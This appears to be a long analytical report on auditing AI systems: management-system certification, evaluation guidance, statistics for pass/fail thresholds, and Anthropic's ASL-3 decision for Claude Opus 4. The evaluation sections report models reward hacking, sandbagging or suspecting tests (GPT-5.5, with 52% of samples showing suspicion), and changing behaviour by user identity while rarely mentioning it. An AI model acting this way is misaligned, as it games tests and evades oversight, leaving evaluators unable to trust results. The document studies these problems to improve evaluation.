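At the design stage of *capAI*, the project manager confirms that the company has defined performance criteria. Later items check whether the model meets them in training, in testing and in real use. But the protocol does not specify how demanding the criteria must be. A company could properly complete these items whether it required its tumour detector to find 70% of tumours or 99%.

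### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023 by two international standards bodies. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on AI, and it need not include any software. To conform, an organisation must, among other things, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of its AI systems, carry out internal audits and correct failures. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition.

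A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the firms that issue the certificates. ISO (2025) presents it as a supplement to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. Its final draft, which ISO prepared in early 2025, contains several requirements that New York's law lacks:

- A certifier can't advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name.
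- The audit team must understand the kind of AI involved and what the client uses it for. Several people can supply this knowledge between them.
- The certifier must have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a certifier is still contracted by the organisation it judges. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports that scholars have criticised the same arrangement among the private bodies that assess high-risk systems under the EU's Act.

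A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer might aim for its model to refuse 90% of dangerous requests, measure the refusal rate each month, report it to managers and investigate any shortfall. An auditor could find this management system in good order even though the model answers one dangerous request in ten. The certificate may also cover only part of the company.

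The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 makes the same distinction in its note on insurance. The certifier's insurance covers damage that arises from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and "is not product liability". Certification firms apply a similar distinction to other management standards. Bureau Veritas tells clients that the mark covers "your management system, not your products", and NQA forbids its clients to put its marks on products or packaging. A separate scheme could certify an AI product and use the management certificate as part of the evidence, but someone would still have to write the product requirements.

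European officials reached a similar view. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The EU's Joint Research Centre explains that existing international standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, while the Act addresses risks to individuals. A developer following such a standard might rate a failure as minor because it would cost the company little, even if it would badly hurt a few patients. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting their own documents. One gives methods for judging whether a system's safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

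### From a principle to a finding

An auditor can't test a principle directly. Someone must turn it into a claim about a particular system, then into a criterion, a metric, a test and a threshold before the auditor can report a finding. The table shows these steps for a hospital tool that recommends drug doses and for a frontier model. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Medical tool | Frontier model | What someone must decide |
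|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | People stay in control of AI | AI should not cause serious harm | Which values deserve an audit |
| Claim | People can override the system | The model does not give serious help with weapons | Which part of the principle to promise |
| Criterion | Clinicians correct dangerous doses before patients receive them | Beginners with the model plan a biological attack little better than beginners without it | What "can override" and "serious help" mean |
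| Metric | Share of dangerous doses that clinicians correct | Difference between the two groups' average scores | Which errors count |
| Test | 40 clinicians each treat 25 simulated patients; 200 of the 1,000 doses are dangerous | 100 beginners draw up plans, half with the model and the internet, half with the internet alone; experts mark the plans out of 100 | How realistic the test must be, and who takes part |
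| Threshold | At least 95% | No more than 10 points | How much risk is acceptable |
| Finding | 180 of 200, or 90%: criterion not met | 7 points, but the true figure could plausibly be 15: unresolved | Who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear |

In the medical case, most of the disagreement is about the word "can". If "can" means that every screen has a working override button, a tester could confirm the claim in an afternoon and the tool would pass. But a clinician who has seen the tool get 500 doses right may approve the next one without reading it. The criterion in the table therefore concerns what clinicians do at their normal pace of work, and the same tool fails it.

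The metric ignores correct doses that clinicians wrongly reject, so a tool whose users rejected every dose would score 100%. The auditor could add a second metric for wrongful rejections, but then someone must decide how many wrongful rejections to accept in order to catch one more dangerous dose. Raji and colleagues say that the choice between false positives and false negatives likewise depends on the organisation's values. The 95% threshold is also a choice. It would let through one dangerous dose in 20, which may be tolerable if "dangerous" means a day of nausea but is plainly too many if it means death.

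For the frontier model, the hardest phrase to interpret is "serious help". A model that repeats a school textbook helps a little, while one that finds the mistake in a failed experiment may help a great deal. The criterion therefore measures uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. The testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on, because a trial with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could get from the product, while a trial without them comes closer to what a thief with a stolen copy could get.

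The result is harder to interpret than the medical one. Suppose the group with the model averages 34 points and the other group 27, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20:

standard error of the difference = 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points

95% confidence interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 4, or about −1 to 15 points

The estimate of 7 is below the threshold of 10, but the data are compatible with anything from no uplift to uplift well over the threshold. An auditor who requires proof of danger before failing a model would pass this one, while an auditor who requires proof of safety would not. A trial with 400 people would roughly halve the width of the interval, but the interval might still include the threshold, and statistics can't determine which standard of proof to use. Anthropic had to make this kind of decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

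Few audits fill in every row. New York's law specifies a metric, the impact ratio, but no threshold. AstraZeneca's auditors had principles and commitments but no test of any model. Usually, either the company under audit fills in a blank row or it stays blank.

### The risk of box-ticking

A common objection to procedures like these is that staff learn to produce the documents the auditor wants without changing the product. Raji and colleagues warn that people may apply a checklist blindly, and advise against yes-or-no questions. Some AstraZeneca employees worried that preparing for the audit was distracting colleagues from its purpose. Using numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a measure tends to become less useful once people try to score well on it. If the hospital tool's maker knew that the test used tenfold overdoses, it could add a warning for those and do nothing about subtler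 errors.

AstraZeneca's auditors tried to avoid box-ticking by asking open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. One of them said the richest information came from follow-up questions. This approach probably makes it harder for staff to recite prepared answers. But two auditors may ask different questions, which makes it difficult to compare departments or to tell whether a company has improved since last year.

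Written criteria also give critics something specific to dispute, even if some staff treat the criteria as a chore. A critic can hardly dispute a bare claim that a tool respects human control. But if the company records that clinicians must correct 95% of dangerous doses, a doctor can object that 95% is too low, a statistician that 200 errors are too few, and a nurse that nobody tested the night shift. Raji and colleagues propose a design history file that would let a later investigator reconstruct the important decisions, and *capAI* assigns a responsible person to each.

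But people can challenge only what they can read. AstraZeneca's audit was for its own decision-makers. Floridi and colleagues intend the full *capAI* protocol to be restricted, though a company may have to disclose it in a legal dispute, and the public scorecard is optional. A patient who received a dangerous dose might have to go to court to learn what error rate the maker had considered acceptable.

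## The 2026 international guidance on measuring what models can do

In July 2026 the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, their joint guidance on testing language models. The institutes work together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The guidance is the Network's first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

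The Network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software asks a model a set of questions and scores the answers, often using a second language model. The Network assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or trials of human uplift. In November, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on separate draft guidance about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

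The Network also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it sets no pass mark. An evaluator could follow every step of its document and still not know whether a score of 12% is reassuring. The American draft it built on, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does cover analysing and reporting results.

The lack of advice on agents is a serious gap, because the most capable models now do much of their work as agents, using tools over many steps. The British institute says the Network will turn to agents next. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, deals mainly with agents. Much of its advice would raise the scores that make a model look dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its products.

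### Measuring the ability named

The Network asks evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute's companion paper adds that evaluators should know which results would change the next decision.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20% of a set of biology problems. In each problem, a scientist describes a failed experiment and the model has to find the mistake. The developer is worried about models that can help with real laboratory work. The test has construct validity if it measures the ability to give that help and not something else, such as recall of textbook facts.

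A multiple-choice version would be easy to score, but with four options a model that guessed at random would get about 25% right and cross the threshold. Written answers are closer to what a scientist needs, but someone has to grade them. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score. It advises them to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

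Grading errors matter a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 problems, and the grading model passes all 12 correct answers and one in ten of the 88 wrong ones. The reported score will be about 21%, which is over the threshold, even though the grading model marked about 91% of the answers correctly.

Evaluators also need something to compare the score with. A model that solves 12% of the problems is a poor assistant if experienced biologists solve 90%, but nearly as good as they are if they solve 15%. The Network therefore recommends human or AI baselines, and notes that the baselines need sound statistics too.

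### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model may score badly because it can't do the task or because the evaluator asked in the wrong way. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to try to bring out a model's full ability. The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which the evaluator changes the wording, the answer format or the amount of reasoning the model may do, and records how each change affects the results.

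This makes it harder to compare models. The Network wants the same scoring rules for every model, but the prompt that works best for one may work badly for another, so using identical prompts is not always the fairest way to measure how much each model can do.

An evaluator who tries many prompts will also find some that work well only on the questions used to test them. The Network calls for three separate sets of questions: two to five for early exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run. Holding questions back protects the result but leaves few for the final run. With 100 problems, the final score would be based on only 20 to 30, and an evaluator who wanted 100 in the final run would need between 333 and 500 in total. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a threshold to check would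 probably do better to decide the size of the final set first and tune on the remaining questions.

An agent's test results depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. OpenAI argues that evaluators should choose a harness to suit the claim they are testing. To find out how much a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance. To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as hard as a realistic adversary would.

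The token budget can change the result as much as the harness does. OpenAI reports that in a British test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound. If the biology model's score also rose by 59%, it would go from 12% to 19%.

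The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 12% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one success 72% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems and the user must be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easier with computer code than with biology. Still, a 20% threshold is ambiguous without a stated number of attempts. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success, since a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can keep trying.

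Scores can also be too high because models sometimes earn credit through a shortcut without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on the time the task takes a human. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

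A model could also fail on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The evaluation group Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI presents the correct answers as reassuring, but the model's suspicion as a reason not to rely on them too heavily, which seems right. Apollo could see the problem only because OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning. A European code of practice addresses what access outside evaluators should get.

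### Reproducing a score without leaking the test

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test and get a similar score. The Network therefore asks evaluators to keep complete logs and record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code, and every setting. The output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model choose its most likely words.

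The same model may also perform differently on different companies' servers. Some providers round off the weights to save memory, and others make mistakes when setting the model up. The Network suggests doing a small trial run and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, to catch a degraded copy before the evaluator has spent the budget.

Evaluations are easiest to reproduce when evaluators publish everything, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. To limit this contamination, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government proposal, recommends holding back part of every test. If a model solved 40% of the published problems and 15% of equally difficult secret ones, the gap would suggest contamination. ISED thinks the risk will fall substantially only if evaluators withhold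 a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair or have correct answers. One solution is for a trusted body to keep the questions and run the tests itself. NIST began a programme of this kind in August, initially for image analysis, as Bordoloi reported in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

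Canada's proposal otherwise favors openness. Evaluators would disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They would not publish dangerous material, such as weapons questions or working methods of bypassing safeguards, but could share it with the developer or a government institute. OpenAI's similar list gives more detail on budgets and harnesses but omits conflicts of interest and confidence intervals. An auditor would need both. A result from an evaluator paid by the developer may be sound, but readers should know about the payment, and without an interval they can't tell how close the score is to the threshold.

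### A score of 12% against a threshold of 20%

Suppose the biology model solves 6 of 50 problems. Its score of 12% is well below the 20% threshold, but the developer wants to know how often the model would solve problems of this kind in general, and 50 problems are a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that true rate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

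The Wilson interval is a good choice for tests that a model either passes or fails. If p is the score, n the number of problems and z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 out of 50, the centre is 14.7% and the half-width is 9.1 points, so the interval runs from about 5.6% to 23.8%. For 12 out of 100, the centre is 13.4% and the half-width is 6.4 points, so the interval runs from about 7.0% to 19.8%. Both models scored 12%, but only the larger test rules out a true rate of 20% at this level of confidence.

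Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works well in large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is unreliable in small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every question, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the model could never succeed. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores. For 5 successes out of 50, the simple formula gives 1.7% to 18.3%, which clears the threshold, but the Wilson interval is 4.3% to 21.4%, which doesn't.

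The table shows how many successes would place the whole Wilson interval on one side of 20%.

| Problems in the test | Clearly below 20% | Unresolved | Clearly above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more |
| 100 | 0–12 | 13–27 | 28 or more |
| 400 | 0–64 | 65–95 | 96 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–175 | 176–224 | 225 or more |

An auditor who clears a model only if the whole interval is below the threshold will rarely clear a dangerous one. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass the 100-problem test about one time in 40. But many safer models will also fail. A model with a true rate of 12% has a 27% chance of passing with 50 problems, 58% with 100 and 99% with 400, so a developer confident that its model is safe has a good reason to pay for a larger test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that in uplift studies, overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm,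 and that evaluators should plan their sample sizes accordingly.

These calculations assume the problems are independent. Suppose a test of 100 problems consists of 20 experiments with five questions about each, and the model answers either all or none of the questions about an experiment. If it solves 10 of the 100, the usual calculation gives an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. But the evaluator has in effect observed 2 successes in 20, for which the interval is 2.8% to 30.1%. Running 50 problems twice gives a better estimate of how the model does on those 50, but it isn't equivalent to running 100 different problems. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for grouped questions gives poor intervals when the test is small.

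A result with no successes can also mislead. If a model fails all of 60 independent trials, its true success rate could still be close to 5%, since a model with a 5% success rate would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of failing all 60. The upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

Rare harms are very hard to rule out by testing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean results to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model that causes harm on 1% of prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same standard would require about 300,000. Kaur's remedy is better elicitation. Suppose an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean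 answers in a fixed test where unsafe models cause harm once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often.

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the problems. It doesn't include errors caused by a weak prompt, a lenient grader or leaked questions, and a larger test won't correct those errors.

### Models that recognise the person asking

The evaluator's identity is another possible source of bias. In the Transluce study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models information about the user, including an email address and a note on the person's work. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already shows the model a logged-in user's email address. The researchers used 280 identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

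Claude did the same four kinds of task for every identity, with about 100 items in each. It had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve a problem. Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name seem to matter.

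Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. When the researchers repeated the full study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. Evaluators therefore can't solve the problem by avoiding a few famous names.

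The study is weaker evidence about capability tests than about tests of behaviour. A model that gives a lower estimate of its chance of solving a problem hasn't necessarily become worse at solving it, and the researchers acknowledge that they mostly didn't measure performance on critical tasks. In their pilot, they detected no effect on tasks with more objective answers. The grading result is more directly relevant because many automated evaluations use a language model as the grader.

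A shift of 1.5 points would be minor in the 100-problem test, where the interval extends more than six points either side of its centre. It would matter more in a test with 1,000 problems, because the interval would narrow to about two points either side while the bias stayed the same. Evaluators could check for the bias as the study did, by running some of the same items under an ordinary user's name.

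Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less useful check. When the user was Askell, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The Network similarly warns that evaluators should report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, but can't treat the absence of such statements as proof that the model is unaware.

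### Sampling real use

Based on results like these, Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't trust testing environments alone and need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, doubts that reviewing random interactions is the answer, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems.

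Chiodo has a good case for measuring common behaviour, because the questions evaluators invent can differ from those people ask. UK AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI, using questions written by people. Question wording explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the model explained only 10–18%, so an evaluator who wrote a narrow set of questions could easily get a misleading result.

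Steinhardt's objection is hard to answer for rare and severe harms. If one conversation in 100,000 gave serious help with a weapon, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and by then someone would already have received the help. Public use also begins too late to inform the decision to release a model. A developer can sample its own employees' conversations before release, but Zhong and colleagues found that models change their behaviour for some users, including people who work at AI companies.

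## Anthropic's capability threshold for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its tests neither showed nor ruled out that the model could seriously help a beginner obtain a biological weapon. Although Anthropic had written down a threshold, a test and the scores that would matter, it still needed judgement to reach a decision.

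The threshold came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, first published in September 2023. Anthropic originally promised in the policy that if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Every earlier Claude model had been at ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop more sophisticated attackers, but not the most capable states. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

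### Interpreting the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An auditor would have to interpret almost every part of this definition.

Anthropic did not define "significantly" with a number, and said in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would require stronger measures, and planned to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Only an auditor with access to the list, not the public, could check a model against it.

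Anthropic judged whether the model would "help" attackers by comparing what they could do with full access to it with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The fixed year is useful because, if each model were compared only with the tools available just before its release, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold. But nobody can give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023, and Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

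The policy's example of a "basic technical background" is an undergraduate STEM degree. That covers both a microbiologist and a civil engineer, who would need very different amounts of help. Anthropic assumed the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. This suggests the engineer is the better test subject.

The main text refers to weapons that people "create/obtain and deploy", while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. With "and", a model would have to help with the whole path to an attack, whereas with "or", help with one stage could be enough. Outside experts found that Opus 4 gave better answers than earlier models about some stages and poor answers about others, so an auditor's verdict could depend on which wording she used.

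The threshold also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests concentrated on biology. An auditor working from its test records would find direct evidence only about biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied partly on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company.

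### The planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the most informative test, a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

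The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic measured uplift as a ratio:

uplift from Opus 4 = 63% / 25% ≈ 2.5

uplift from Sonnet 4 = 42% / 25% ≈ 1.7

The published uplift figures are 2.53 and 1.70. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

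That was reasonable given the size of the groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.9, above the threshold of 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Sonnet 4's interval would be about 1.1 to 2.5, entirely below the threshold. If the ± figures are margins of error for the averages, both intervals are wider and even Sonnet 4 isn't clearly below the threshold.

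No model could have reached the upper line in this trial. When the control group averages 25%, a perfect score of 100% gives an uplift of only 4, and a raw uplift of 0.75 if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores. The upper figures of 5 and 0.8 match a perfect score against a control group that averages 20%. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the upper line. An auditor could catch this before a trial by checking which results are possible for different control scores.

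The scores are also weak evidence of how close anyone came to a real weapon. All the participants made critical failures, so a score of 63% does not mean a plan would work 63% of the time. Anthropic called written trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. It said it kept a similar threshold anyway to be conservative.

Other tests gave a mixed picture:

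| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the ability; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was the previous model |
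| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Interviews by biosecurity experts | None; the experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors remaining |

Opus 4 scored above the threshold on some tests, below it on others, and neither clearly above nor below on the rest. The policy had no formula for combining these results. An auditor who counted passes, meaning scores below the threshold, would give a quiz the same weight as a two-day trial. An auditor who required a pass on every test would have failed even the previous model, which had already beaten the experts on the image questions.

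### When a company cannot rule out the danger

Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only by making an affirmative case that its abilities were far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't make that case, for example because the evidence was unclear, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and an uplift somewhere between 1.7 and 3.6 is too uncertain to meet it. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipated that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk even when models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

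A false alarm would also do fairly little harm, since Anthropic would only have spent money on classifiers and sometimes blocked legitimate biologists. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

The uncertain results were only one reason for the decision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had decided, after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start improving them. The safeguards were therefore well advanced by the time the trial results were in. It is unclear from this case whether Anthropic would have read the same results as cautiously if that had meant delaying the release by six months.

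Anthropic also made the decision internally. One team tested the model and a second team criticised its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the final decision. Anthropic consulted outside experts, but the policy gave none of them a veto. In this case the executives were more cautious than a favourable test result required, but an auditor would want to know what stops them from overruling a result that calls for caution.

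Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed one threshold, so it also had to show that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4, which was meant for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. The tests for this were less developed. One set of questions about creative biology had no clear pass mark and no measured human baseline. Opus 4 was clearly below the lower score threshold on four of six computational tasks, but many of its answers to the other two were above it. Anthropic found that models could do well on some of these tasks by recalling published work, which was not the ability it wanted to measure. It concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold, relying partly on two days of questioning by one expert.

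A high risk was harder to rule out for later models. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

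The same thing happened with a separate threshold for automating AI research. That month Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, so that its case didn't rest on those assessments alone.

### The policy in 2026

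Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

Anthropic kept the threshold for helping beginners but narrowed it to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". An auditor must still decide what "significantly help" means. Anthropic no longer states the 2023 baseline with this threshold, but still uses it in a second one, for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the second threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to such weapons.

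The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to deploy a model past the threshold without the required safeguards. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the beginners' threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic expects to meet this standard at present, but says it cannot commit to following all its industry recommendations alone.

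Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public case for action by other companies, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more advanced models alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

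GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. That balance seems right for judging Anthropic's candour, but the change makes an auditor's job harder. A company can break a rule to apply ASL-3 unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, whereas whether it has made a strong argument depends on who is judging. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

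Version 3.4 provides for some outside review. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk. An external reviewer must examine the report if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outside readers could not judge its conclusions. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees aspects of Anthropic's governance, can also request an external review.

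These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on work from companies like it. The trust must approve them. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning and its decisions about what to withhold. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

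About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review is closer to an ordinary audit, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed the report on Opus 4 without considering whether 2.8 was a sensible threshold.

Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It publishes each version with a list of changes, so an auditor can at least tell which version applied on the day of a test.

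### One result under three policies

OpenAI set its equivalent threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording resembles Anthropic's, but the differences could change the verdict on a model.

| Policy | Who receives the help | Compared with | What the help must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 | Significantly help them create or obtain and deploy a weapon |
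| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same | No year given | The same, for chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningfully assist them, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat |

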